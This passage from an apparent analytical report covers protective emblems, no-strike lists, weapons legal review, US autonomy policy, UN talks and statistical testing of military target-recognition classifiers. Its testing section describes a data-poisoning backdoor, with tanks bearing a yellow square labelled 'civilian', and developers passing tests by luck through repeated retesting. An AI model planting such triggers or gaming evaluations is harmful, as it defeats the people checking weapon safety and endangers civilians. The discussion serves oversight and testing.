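| Target is shelling his troops | 50 | 100 | 67% | 40 |
| Same, and he expects little blame | 50 | 25 | 33% | 10 |

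When there are few fakes, even the commander in the last row does better to respect the sign. Once there are more than ten, he is tempted to ignore it everywhere, which puts all 20 hospitals in danger although their staff have done nothing wrong. The law doesn't permit this because, as Just Security points out, criminal conduct by the enemy doesn't remove the duty to protect civilians. But an army that expects its commanders to hold fire while being shelled should want fakes to stay rare.

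Automation may make fakes more common. If human crews spare a depot with a red cross 60% of the time and a machine spares it every time, a fake cross gives more protection against the machine. Hinck and colleagues expect people to be more tempted to misuse a sign that can halt an attack automatically. Referring each case to a person doesn't fully remove this temptation, since the pause may give the target time to shoot down the waiting weapon.

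Galliott and Scholz's answer is for the weapon to abort only when it detects an *unexpected* sign. If analysts already know about the red cross on a depot and have good evidence that it is fake, they can mark it as expected, and the attack goes ahead. This deals with known fakes, but the check then can't stop an attack on a real hospital whose sign analysts have wrongly judged to be fake. A new fake would still stop at least one attack. The weapon would log each abort so that the army could ask the Red Cross about the site afterwards. However, Hinck and colleagues warn that a drone with poor communications may turn away without its operator finding out.

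Galliott and Scholz would also publish the software and training images worldwide, so that researchers could find weaknesses and poorer countries could afford the check. Publishing would probably improve recognition of real emblems, but it would also let an enemy use the network to design patterns that fool it. It still seems the better choice, because anyone can already paint an ordinary fake, and hospitals benefit whenever researchers find and fix a failure to recognise a real emblem.

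### Lists of protected sites

A no-strike list gives the coordinates of places that a force must not attack. A weapon can compare its aim point with the list even in fog or darkness, because it doesn't need to recognise anything. The enemy also can't add a site to the list by painting a protective sign on it.

A no-strike list helps only if the weapon carries it. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which would have identified the hospital. A list stored permanently in the aircraft's fire-control system might have prevented the attack, which is a good argument for that part of Galliott and Scholz's proposal.

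Lists also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Death tolls vary, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* gives at least 165 schoolgirls. It cites press reports that internal US investigations traced the strike to outdated data, because of which the school was mistaken for a military base. The investigators blamed human error, and AI's role remains unclear. A red-cross detector would not have helped, because schools don't normally display the emblem, and a list of schools would have helped only if someone had updated it.

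Aid groups can supply fresher information, but armies don't always trust it. In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office has passed on locations emailed by aid groups without checking them first. Mistakes in such lists give a force an excuse to disregard them, and a force that wants to attack hospitals can use an accurate list to locate its targets. Software could address the mistakes by comparing new entries with satellite images, but this wouldn't stop a force from acting in bad faith.

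### Radio beacons

Hinck and colleagues propose that a hospital identify itself by continuously sending a radar signal with its position and a secure code. The weapon finds its own position by GPS and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered at the hospital's location and whether the code is genuine. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and abandons the attack if the tag responds.

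The signal could reach a missile up to 30 seconds before impact, which is long enough to turn away. But the scheme protects the hospital only if every step succeeds. If the radar signal, the database check and the tag each work 95% of the time, independently, all three work together only 86% of the time (0.95³). As with paired sensors, letting any one of them block the attack would be safer, because all three would fail together only about once in 8,000 cases. It would also make faking easier, because the enemy would have to imitate only one signal. Hinck and colleagues suggest bringing in a person when a signal is missing, which is a sensible compromise if the radio link works.

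An enemy could also jam the beacon, and every army would have to fit receivers to new weapons and convert or retire old ones. Ambulances and medics on foot are harder to protect than buildings because they move too often for a database to track, and a long-range transmitter would reveal nearby troops. Hinck and colleagues recommend short-range tags or painted emblems for them, but this raises the problem of the last two seconds again.

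Hinck and colleagues also consider reversing the scheme and tagging every handheld weapon, so that a machine would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This fits the presumption of civilian status much better than any emblem does, because civilians wouldn't have to do anything. But a fighter could pass as protected by removing his tag, and few armies would agree to make their soldiers' rifles traceable by radio. The scheme also wouldn't distinguish an armed soldier who had surrendered from one who was still fighting. They report no tests of any of these designs.

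### The digital emblem

The ICRC's digital emblem would mark the servers, networks and data of hospitals and aid organisations so that military hackers could recognise them as protected during cyber operations. A missile's camera could not read it, but its technical requirements are still useful for anyone designing a beacon, because in both cases the sign has to be verified by something other than its appearance.

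D'Cunha and Vignati describe two requirements in detail. The emblem must be decentralised, with no international body approving each use, as is already the case for painted red crosses. It must also allow "covert inspection", meaning that a party can check an emblem without the hospital noticing, as it can with a flag on a roof. If checking revealed the checker, attackers would avoid checking, since a sudden burst of queries would reveal that an operation was coming.

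The radio scheme above fails this test because the weapon transmits a query to the hospital's tag, which can warn the people there. Hinck and colleagues see this warning as an advantage because it might let people evacuate, but an attacker would probably see it as a reason not to install the equipment.

The emblem must also be authenticated, usually with a digital signature. A hospital keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to sign a statement such as "this server belongs to a hospital", and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. An authority that the checker trusts signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a hospital. Browsers check websites in much the same way.

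Hinck and colleagues would make the ICRC the central authority for their proposed emblem, with the power to issue and revoke certificates, whereas the ICRC advisers insist on decentralisation. A central authority could cancel misused emblems quickly, but it could also become a bottleneck or a target for political pressure. Under a decentralised system, each checker must decide whether to trust a certificate from an enemy's health ministry, which is hardest during a war.

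Signatures are harder to use on moving objects. Someone could record a hospital's signed radio message and replay it from an ammunition depot. Including the coordinates and the time in the signed message prevents this for a fixed building, but an ambulance would have to sign a new position every few seconds or answer a fresh query each time, and the query would again reveal the checker. A standard certificate also may not fit on a passive radio tag, since it takes up one to two kilobytes and the tag holds about one.

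The digital emblem was still under development in 2026. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, began work on it in July 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated 6 June, sets out the use cases and requirements. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July (Order of Malta, *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II*, 2026). A related technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (ITU), is not due until January 2028. Once the technical standards are final, the ICRC plans to discuss with states how to bring the emblem into the law of war. According to Just Security, proposals for new emblems for autonomous weapons face high technical hurdles, and standards for recognising the existing emblems should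 come first.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this statement, and a certificate proves that an authority vouched for the key. Neither proves that the authority was honest, that nobody has stolen the key or that the building is still a hospital. The signature stays valid even if soldiers later move a rocket battery into the courtyard.

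A camera might detect rockets at a hospital, but that alone would not justify an attack. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Armed guards and rifles taken from the wounded don't count as harmful acts, so a classifier that outputs "weapons present" could easily mislead a governor. The safest design would hold fire whenever it detects a valid emblem and pass evidence of misuse to people who can investigate and issue the warning.

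Hinck and colleagues suggest that an authority could revoke the certificate of a single misused emblem or of every emblem used by an offending side. Revoking one could help to keep fakes rare, but revoking them all would also remove the signs from genuine hospitals. Patients there would still be protected by law, but a weapon could not distinguish the hospitals from other buildings.

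## Legal review of a weapon with learned target recognition

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check new weapons in advance, a process called a weapons legal review. An army should find out whether a missile can recognise a red cross before buying it. Reviewers can catch a perception problem like this years before any governor applies a rule, but only if they ask what the weapon will mistake for a target as well as what it is meant to hit.

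### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts while the weapon is still a design, when changes cost less. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad has the same duty and can't rely on the seller's review alone, because the buyer may have joined different treaties and may expect to fight in different places.

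Article 36 lets each state decide who carries out the review. Some defence ministries give the job to a legal office, others to a committee that includes engineers and doctors. States don't have to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn what a review concluded.

A weapon that is unlawful in all circumstances, such as poison gas, fails the review. "Some circumstances" is harder to interpret. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol takes it to mean the normal use the state expects at the time of the review, so lawyers needn't reject a rifle because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. If Wood is right that an autonomous weapon's lawfulness depends largely on where commanders use it, the reviewers have to find out where that will be.

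Few states are known to conduct legal reviews of weapons systematically. In a 2006 guide to such reviews, the ICRC said it knew of only a limited number of states with procedures in place. Later estimates have mostly been around 20, out of more than 170 parties to the Protocol. Other states may review weapons without announcing it.

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974. *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review whenever a military department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. American lawyers traditionally ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Almost any weapon passes the last test if it can be aimed at tanks in an empty desert. Protection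 for people elsewhere then depends on the conditions attached to the approval.

### A loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles

Suppose a state wants to buy a loitering munition that uses a camera and a neural network to search for armoured vehicles, and dives on the first one it recognises. No operator confirms the target. The state would use it to stop an armoured invasion across open desert, with flights of up to 30 minutes.

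The reviewers first list the civilian objects that might resemble a target. Bulldozers and excavators have tracks and a heavy, boxy shape. Combine harvesters might also confuse the network, and so might an old tank on a plinth outside a museum. They then ask how often the munition labels each kind of object "armoured vehicle", and how many of each it is likely to encounter. The numbers below are invented:

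| Object | Share labelled "armoured vehicle" | Number in the desert area | Number in a nearby town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy armoured vehicles | 90% | 30 | 5 |
| Construction vehicles | 5% | 0 | 60 |
| Cars and lorries | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

In the desert, the munition would flag an average of 27 armoured vehicles and 0.01 civilian ones if it scanned everything in the area. If it encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it flags, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is about 1 in 2,700. In the town, it would flag an average of 4.5 armoured vehicles, three construction vehicles and one car or lorry. The chance of hitting a civilian vehicle there is about 47%, even though the munition's error rates haven't changed.

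The supplier's overall figure could easily hide this. If the test set contained 1,000 civilian vehicles, only 20 of them construction vehicles, the munition would correctly ignore 99.8% of the civilian vehicles. A lawyer who knew only that figure would have no reason to worry about the town. The lawyer therefore needs separate results for each kind of object, with estimates of their uncertainty, because 20 construction vehicles are far too few to establish a rate of 5%.

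An approval might contain these limits:

- The munition may search only inside coordinates that a drone or patrol has surveyed in the past three hours, without finding any construction vehicles.
- It may fly for no more than 30 minutes, and only in daylight.
- It must run the software version that the testers examined, with the confidence threshold they used.
- If it loses its position or leaves the area, it must abandon the search.

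A governor can enforce most of these limits without the classifier, but the survey depends on people. Requiring a survey is still better than requiring "open desert", which also has doubtful cases. For example, a road crew working with five bulldozers in the middle of the desert would raise the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 105.

Restricting where the munition can be used does little to protect armoured ambulances, because they travel with the units they serve. The reviewers could require an operator to look at the video before the munition dives, or require the munition to recognise the emblem from far enough away to turn aside. If neither is possible, they have to decide whether attacking an enemy column is lawful when the munition may select the ambulance as its target. An approval that does not address this question is incomplete, even if the figures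 for bulldozers are good.

### When the front moves to the town

Two weeks into the war, the enemy withdraws to the town. The munition and its software haven't changed, but the existing approval no longer covers what the commander wants to do, because the reviewers accepted the risk for an area without construction vehicles and there are 60 in the town.

This doesn't make the munition unlawful in every town. The reviewers could approve a different use in which an operator confirms each target, or testers could try the munition on the types of excavator found in the town. The error rates in the town might also be higher than those in the table, because the tests took place against sand and the town has walls, shadows and parked vehicles. Engineers call such a difference between the conditions of testing and use "distribution shift".

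Nobody has modified the weapon, so the engineers have no reason to request another legal review. The mission planners have to notice that the conditions have changed, which is much easier if the approval is a short list of things they can check. The US Department of Defense requires commanders to use such weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification and approval. That duty should rule out using the weapon in the town, provided that the people who tell the commander what the approval covers have read it.

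Other changes should also reopen the review, including a retrained network, a new camera, a new type of target, or an enemy who starts to use decoys. An unexplained strike on a civilian vehicle should reopen it too, even if everyone followed the instructions.

### What learned recognition adds

Lawyers already depend on engineers when they review an ordinary shell, and engineers understand its physics well enough to estimate its behavior between tested conditions. If they measure the blast at 20 degrees and at 40, they can estimate it at 30. But tests are almost the only way to learn how a neural network will behave. A network that ignores yellow and orange bulldozers in tests may still attack a yellow one with its blade raised, and nobody can discover this by reading the network's weights.

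Retraining after approval can change the results. Suppose the supplier adds pictures of a new enemy tank to the training data. The updated network recognises 95% of armoured vehicles instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 0.05% of cars and lorries instead of 0.1%. But it also wrongly flags 12% of construction vehicles, up from 5%. On the supplier's set of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the share correctly ignored falls only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The update is an improvement in the desert, but in the town it raises the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from about 47% to about 62%.

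A supplier may also refuse to hand over its training images or its full test results, because they are trade secrets or another government has classified them. The reviewers then can't tell whether the network was trained or tested on excavators. A rich state can run its own tests, but a small one may lack the test range or the vehicles. The cautious response is to treat a missing result as a reason not to approve that use, much as a governor can treat missing information as "unknown" and hold fire. A buyer has the most leverage before it signs the contract, which is another reason to begin the review early.

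The lawyers also have to decide whether the munition is still directed at military objectives if it hits a bulldozer in 1 attack out of 105. Neither Article 36 nor the duty of distinction sets an acceptable error rate. Engineers can't decide this for the lawyers, who need to know which vehicles produced the errors and whether an easy change would have prevented them to make a sensible judgment.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

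Supporters of continuous review argue that a single approval makes little sense for software that changes every month. They want the state to keep monitoring the weapon, test each new version, and consult the lawyers again when the results or the surroundings change. The example of the retrained munition supports their argument, because reviewers who stopped after the first version would have missed the new danger to construction vehicles.

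One objection to reviewing every software update is that no legal office could keep up. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone. If each were an armed system with its own recognition software and one update a month, Ukraine's lawyers would have 4,800 versions a year to review, or about 92 a week. Soldiers may also die because of the delay if the enemy changes its camouflage and the corrected software waits six weeks for legal approval.

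This is a good objection to a full review of every update, but not to continuous review. The testers could keep a fixed set of images and record separate results for tanks, construction vehicles, ambulances and other important groups. An update that stayed within agreed margins in every group would go ahead under the existing approval, but one that raised the figure for construction vehicles from 5% to 12% would go to a lawyer. Software can run this comparison overnight. The comparison would miss objects that nobody had thought to photograph, so the state would still need field reports and occasional full reviews.

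Someone must also control who can change the software. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that a June 2026 US presidential memorandum bars companies from modifying a fielded government AI system without prior federal approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing the network that the lawyers reviewed. But it doesn't give the lawyers the test results, and an official who approves an update may never ask for them.

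### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and its current public text took effect on 25 January 2023. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain weapons also need a senior review in addition to the legal review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon after a preliminary legal review and before formal development. Three must approve it again after the legal review is complete and before the armed forces field it.

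Whether the desert munition needs the senior review depends on how it is used. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the department should clarify how narrow such a group must be. The glossary already rules out the broadest groups, such as a general class of targets and even a particular model of tank. A munition sent to find any armoured vehicle is therefore autonomous, while one sent after a particular tank formation can count as semi-autonomous.

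Just Security describes a tank formation that a drone spots 20 minutes before the munitions arrive. By then the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the munitions search for them one by one, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. Recognising the tanks doesn't settle this, because the network identifies a type of vehicle, not the individual vehicles the operator saw.

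Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from the senior review, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Patriot would probably be exempt when it defends a base against missiles. Exempt systems still need a legal review and testing. The exemption makes sense given how little time a missile leaves to respond, but it removes a layer of scrutiny from a kind of weapon with a record of fatal misclassification.

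The Department of Defense has fairly demanding testing requirements. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must stop or request operator input if they can't stay within the intended time and area. Officials must check that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets". Testers must confirm that a learned system can be reprogrammed quickly, and any later change needs appropriate testing. A system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use must be in place before the weapon is fielded.

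A new senior review is required if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, though the deputy secretary can waive it when a military need is urgent. The list covers the right changes, including the move from desert to town, but does not define how much retraining counts as substantial. The public text also sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

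The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By late November no new text appeared to be public, although the department may have issued one without releasing it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to raise concerns about a revision that would speed up fielding or compress testing, and to ask how the department would limit those risks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents to Congress.

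Lawyers in a related field are already under pressure to review weapons quickly. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers have about ten days to complete a review once they have the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Ten days may be plenty for a net gun, but for a learned classifier, much depends on whether the "necessary information" includes results for each kind of object. If it does, the ten days don't begin until the supplier provides those results.

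According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the same memo bars the services from repeating one another's safety reviews for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing reviews saves time, and it is reasonable if "the same use" includes the same surroundings. An approval for a desert base rests on the assumption that almost nothing harmless is flying nearby, which would be false at a base beside a civilian airport.

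Monitoring looks like the weakest part of the American system. Without it, nobody will notice if a deployed weapon's approval has lapsed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

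CSIS also warns that the software that selects the target may be outside the weapon. A command network could label a vehicle as a tank and send its coordinates to a simple guided bomb. Lawyers who reviewed only the bomb would conclude that it reliably hits the coordinates it receives, and would never examine the classifier that chose them. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software, which seems right and increasingly urgent. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an unpublished American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

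### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles that restate the duty to review new weapons. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. The approval for the desert munition sets the same kinds of limit. Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2023 text is a binding treaty.

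The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without any new binding rule on reliability, target types or legal review. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts had reached consensus on elements of such an instrument before the conference but had not settled its legal status.

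About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed beginning formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

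The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The desert munition targets vehicles, so whether the treaty would ban it depends on the meaning of "unpredictable". Its makers can predict that it will attack about one construction vehicle in 20, but not which one. If that is predictable enough, the bulldozer driver's protection would come from the restrictions on where the munition may fly. Negotiators have until 2028 to decide whether to make any of those restrictions binding.

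## Testing learned target recognition

Testers measure how often the desert munition mistakes an excavator for a tank by showing it many people and vehicles whose true labels they know, then counting its mistakes. They need a separate error rate for each condition in which the army will use the weapon, because an average can hide a high error rate in one condition, as it did when researchers pooled bright and dark images of a taxiway.

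### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a classifier has a probability *p* of labelling a civilian as a target. The chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no mistakes, they can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, which gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

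For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the highest error rate the testers can't rule out is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, they can claim a rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the mistake, the testers have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different network.

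The trials must also include the kind of case the claim is about. Testing the classifier on 30,000 images of tanks does not measure how often it mislabels civilians. A claim that it misses fewer than 1 surrender in 10,000 requires trials with 30,000 surrenders, and people would have to act out or simulate every one.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose testers photograph 100 excavators 300 times each. If the classifier mistakes one photo of an excavator for a tank, it will probably do the same with other photos of that excavator. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such a sample is worth as

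*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of photos of each excavator and ρ is the correlation between results for the same one. With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 photos are worth about 200 independent trials, which supports a claim of 1.5% at best. Photographing more excavators would help much more than taking more photos of the same ones.

### Multiplying by conditions

An army that expects four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three mixes of civilians has 60 conditions to test. Running 30,000 error-free trials in each would take 1.8 million in total. If the testers spread 30,000 trials evenly over the 60 conditions, each condition gets 500, and 500 trials without an error rule out only error rates above 0.6% for that condition.

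Even 1.8 million trials don't make the army 95% sure that all 60 limits hold, because each unsafe condition has up to a 5% chance of passing its own test. Being 95% sure of all 60 together would take about 71,000 clean trials per condition, or 4.3 million in total.

There are far more than 60 real conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists temperature, cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife and bystanders among the factors that can vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations". That is too many to test even once each, let alone 30,000 times.

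Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. Ten factors with four settings each have about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings at least once. This is a good way to find failures caused by two conditions together, such as low sun and snow. It doesn't measure how often the classifier fails, and it can miss failures that require three conditions at once.

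The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to approve the weapon for fewer conditions. An army that rules out fog and towns can't use the weapon there, but it no longer has to make claims about those conditions that it can't support. It could also accept a weaker claim about errors, such as 1 in 100, where an operator checks each target on video good enough to notice a mistake.

### Distribution shift

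These calculations all assume that the test cases come from the same source as the cases the weapon will encounter. Distribution shift violates that assumption, and how much less reliable the calculations become depends on what has changed.

Familiar conditions may be more or less common in use than they were in testing, which can change a classifier's average error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of civilians in clear weather and 4% in fog. If 10% of the test images were foggy and the rest were clear, the average error rate was 0.49%. In a valley where 40% of encounters happen in fog, the average rises to 1.66%. To calculate the new average, testers need separate error rates for clear weather and fog, not just the original average.

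Objects may also come to look different in ways that the tests never covered. If every test took place without snow, then even a large number of error-free trials can't show how high the error rate in snow might be. The classifier might do well in snow, but testers would have to try it there to find out.

An object's meaning may also change while its appearance stays the same. For example, fighters might start using the kind of white pickup truck that only farmers used last year. A classifier trained on last year's images would keep labelling the fighters' trucks "civilian", and after retraining it might label the farmers' trucks "military".

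A monitor that warns when incoming images have drifted from the test images should detect snow fairly well, but it would probably miss the fighters in white pickups. A drift warning also doesn't show whether the error rate has risen.

### What simulated and staged trials miss

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of test missions. A hundred computers could run 1.8 million five-minute missions in about two months, even if the weapon's software runs no faster than real time. Testers can also simulate dangerous scenes, such as a child standing next to a tank, without endangering anyone.

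A simulated village contains only what its designers put in it, so if none of them thought of a funeral, the weapon is never tested on one, however many missions it flies. Simulated images also differ from real ones in ways that a person would barely notice but that may affect a neural network. The Department of Defense calls such differences a "reality gap" and advises testers to use simulation alongside live tests, not in place of them.

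Testers can measure part of this gap by building the same scenes on a test range and in the simulator. If the classifier mislabels 1% of civilians in the simulated scenes and 3% in the real ones, the simulator understates the error rate by a factor of three for those scenes. The factor could be quite different in scenes they haven't built.

Staged trials use real light and real cameras, but the people in them are acting. Soldiers who play civilians may walk like soldiers, and volunteers who pretend to surrender probably raise their hands the way the instructor showed them. Rare events are also unlikely to turn up. If one real encounter in 5,000 involves a man carrying a wounded friend, 1,000 staged encounters have only an 18% chance of including one, even if they are a fair sample of real life. Testers can stage rare cases on purpose, but only the ones they think of.

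A structured search for hazards can find problems that earlier safety checks missed. The 2025 guidebook describes a 2023 case in which an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already been through the mandatory safety process. Before its flight tests, experts worked out which control actions could be dangerous and what might cause them, found 50 more safety-critical issues, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Finding those issues through more random trials would have been slow and dangerous.

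### Testing against an opponent

The 3/*n* limit doesn't apply when an enemy chooses the cases. For deliberate deception, testers should report what their red team knew, how long it had, what materials it used and how often it succeeded. If the red team can't fool the classifier in two days with cardboard and paint, that is useful evidence, but an enemy with six months and a captured drone might still succeed.

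An attack during training is even harder to find by counting errors. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data, for example by adding a few hundred pictures of tanks that have a small yellow square on the turret and are labeled "civilian". The network might then classify ordinary tanks correctly but classify any tank with the square as civilian. Ordinary test images contain no yellow squares, so the classifier could pass every trial. Testers need access to the training data to have a good chance of noticing the attack.

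### What American guidance requires

Three years ago the US Air Force was poorly prepared for this kind of testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) credits the service with 75 years of rigorous test practice. But according to Federal News Network, the study also found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it demanded of its other weapons. Its test system was designed for physical hardware. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) reports that the academies called for immediate and sustained investment, including in testing.

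More detailed rules followed in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for operational testing, which checks whether a finished system works in realistic use. (The 2025 guidebook is mainly for developmental testing, which looks for faults while engineers are still building the system.)

The manual's most useful requirement is an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training and tuning data, and it must include kinds of examples absent from those data, so that it tests for distribution shift as well as ordinary errors.

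The test data should be kept secret because developers who can retest as often as they like will eventually pass by luck. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true error rate of 1%, on the same 300 images. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 63%. The company could then submit that version in good faith with a claimed error rate of less than 1%, although it is no better than the others.

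The department also requires tests against attempts to evade the classifier and to poison its data, and wants testers to detect drift after the weapon enters service. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but these are a weak basis for judging a governor unless testers break them down by condition.

The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, including the general-purpose models at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the department considers the test methods too immature. The department is being honest about the methods, but the gap is worrying if the armed forces use such models to choose targets before adequate test methods exist.

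### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the armed services that want them. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that it previously had 94 staff. Hegseth argued that the office's redundant functions slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

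GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, shows how the office's workload changed:

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programmes per post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The second row divides the number of programmes on the office's oversight list by the number of posts. That list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. If it had stayed at 265, each post would have had almost six programmes in January 2026. So the office recovered part of its capacity, but much of the apparent improvement comes from overseeing fewer programmes.

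In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees ask Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They quote GAO's warning of a higher risk that weapons will reach troops "with undocumented shortfalls". Some staff took on programmes in unfamiliar fields, and for about two months they struggled to oversee programmes because they couldn't access the central store of test data. The members add that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

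The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, but the warnings come from the auditors. None of this shows that any particular classifier received a worse test, and the armed services still have their own testers. A programme that leaves the list must still follow the manual, but it loses an outside reviewer, the person most likely to ask why a test of 1,000 civilian vehicles included only 20 excavators. The cuts look badly timed, even if some of the office's work was redundant, because learned classifiers were making such questions more important.

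### REBAR: scoring by difficulty and confidence

A machine can behave badly even if its classifier passes every test. The DARPA-funded REBAR benchmark by Diller and colleagues tests the whole machine in simulation. The team broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things a computer can measure, such as whether a drone spotted a particular vehicle. Each measurement is pass or fail and has a difficulty rating of up to 100.

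The easiest condition of a flight determines its rating. In the vehicle-spotting example, a flight five hours from solar noon with light rain, some fog and an altitude of 3,000 metres rates 20, because the rain alone rates only 20. This prevents a drone from earning a high rating on a flight that was hard in just one way.

The rule works less well for failures. On the same scale, a flight through the thickest fog with no rain rates only 10, so a drone that failed to find a vehicle there would appear to have failed a very easy test.

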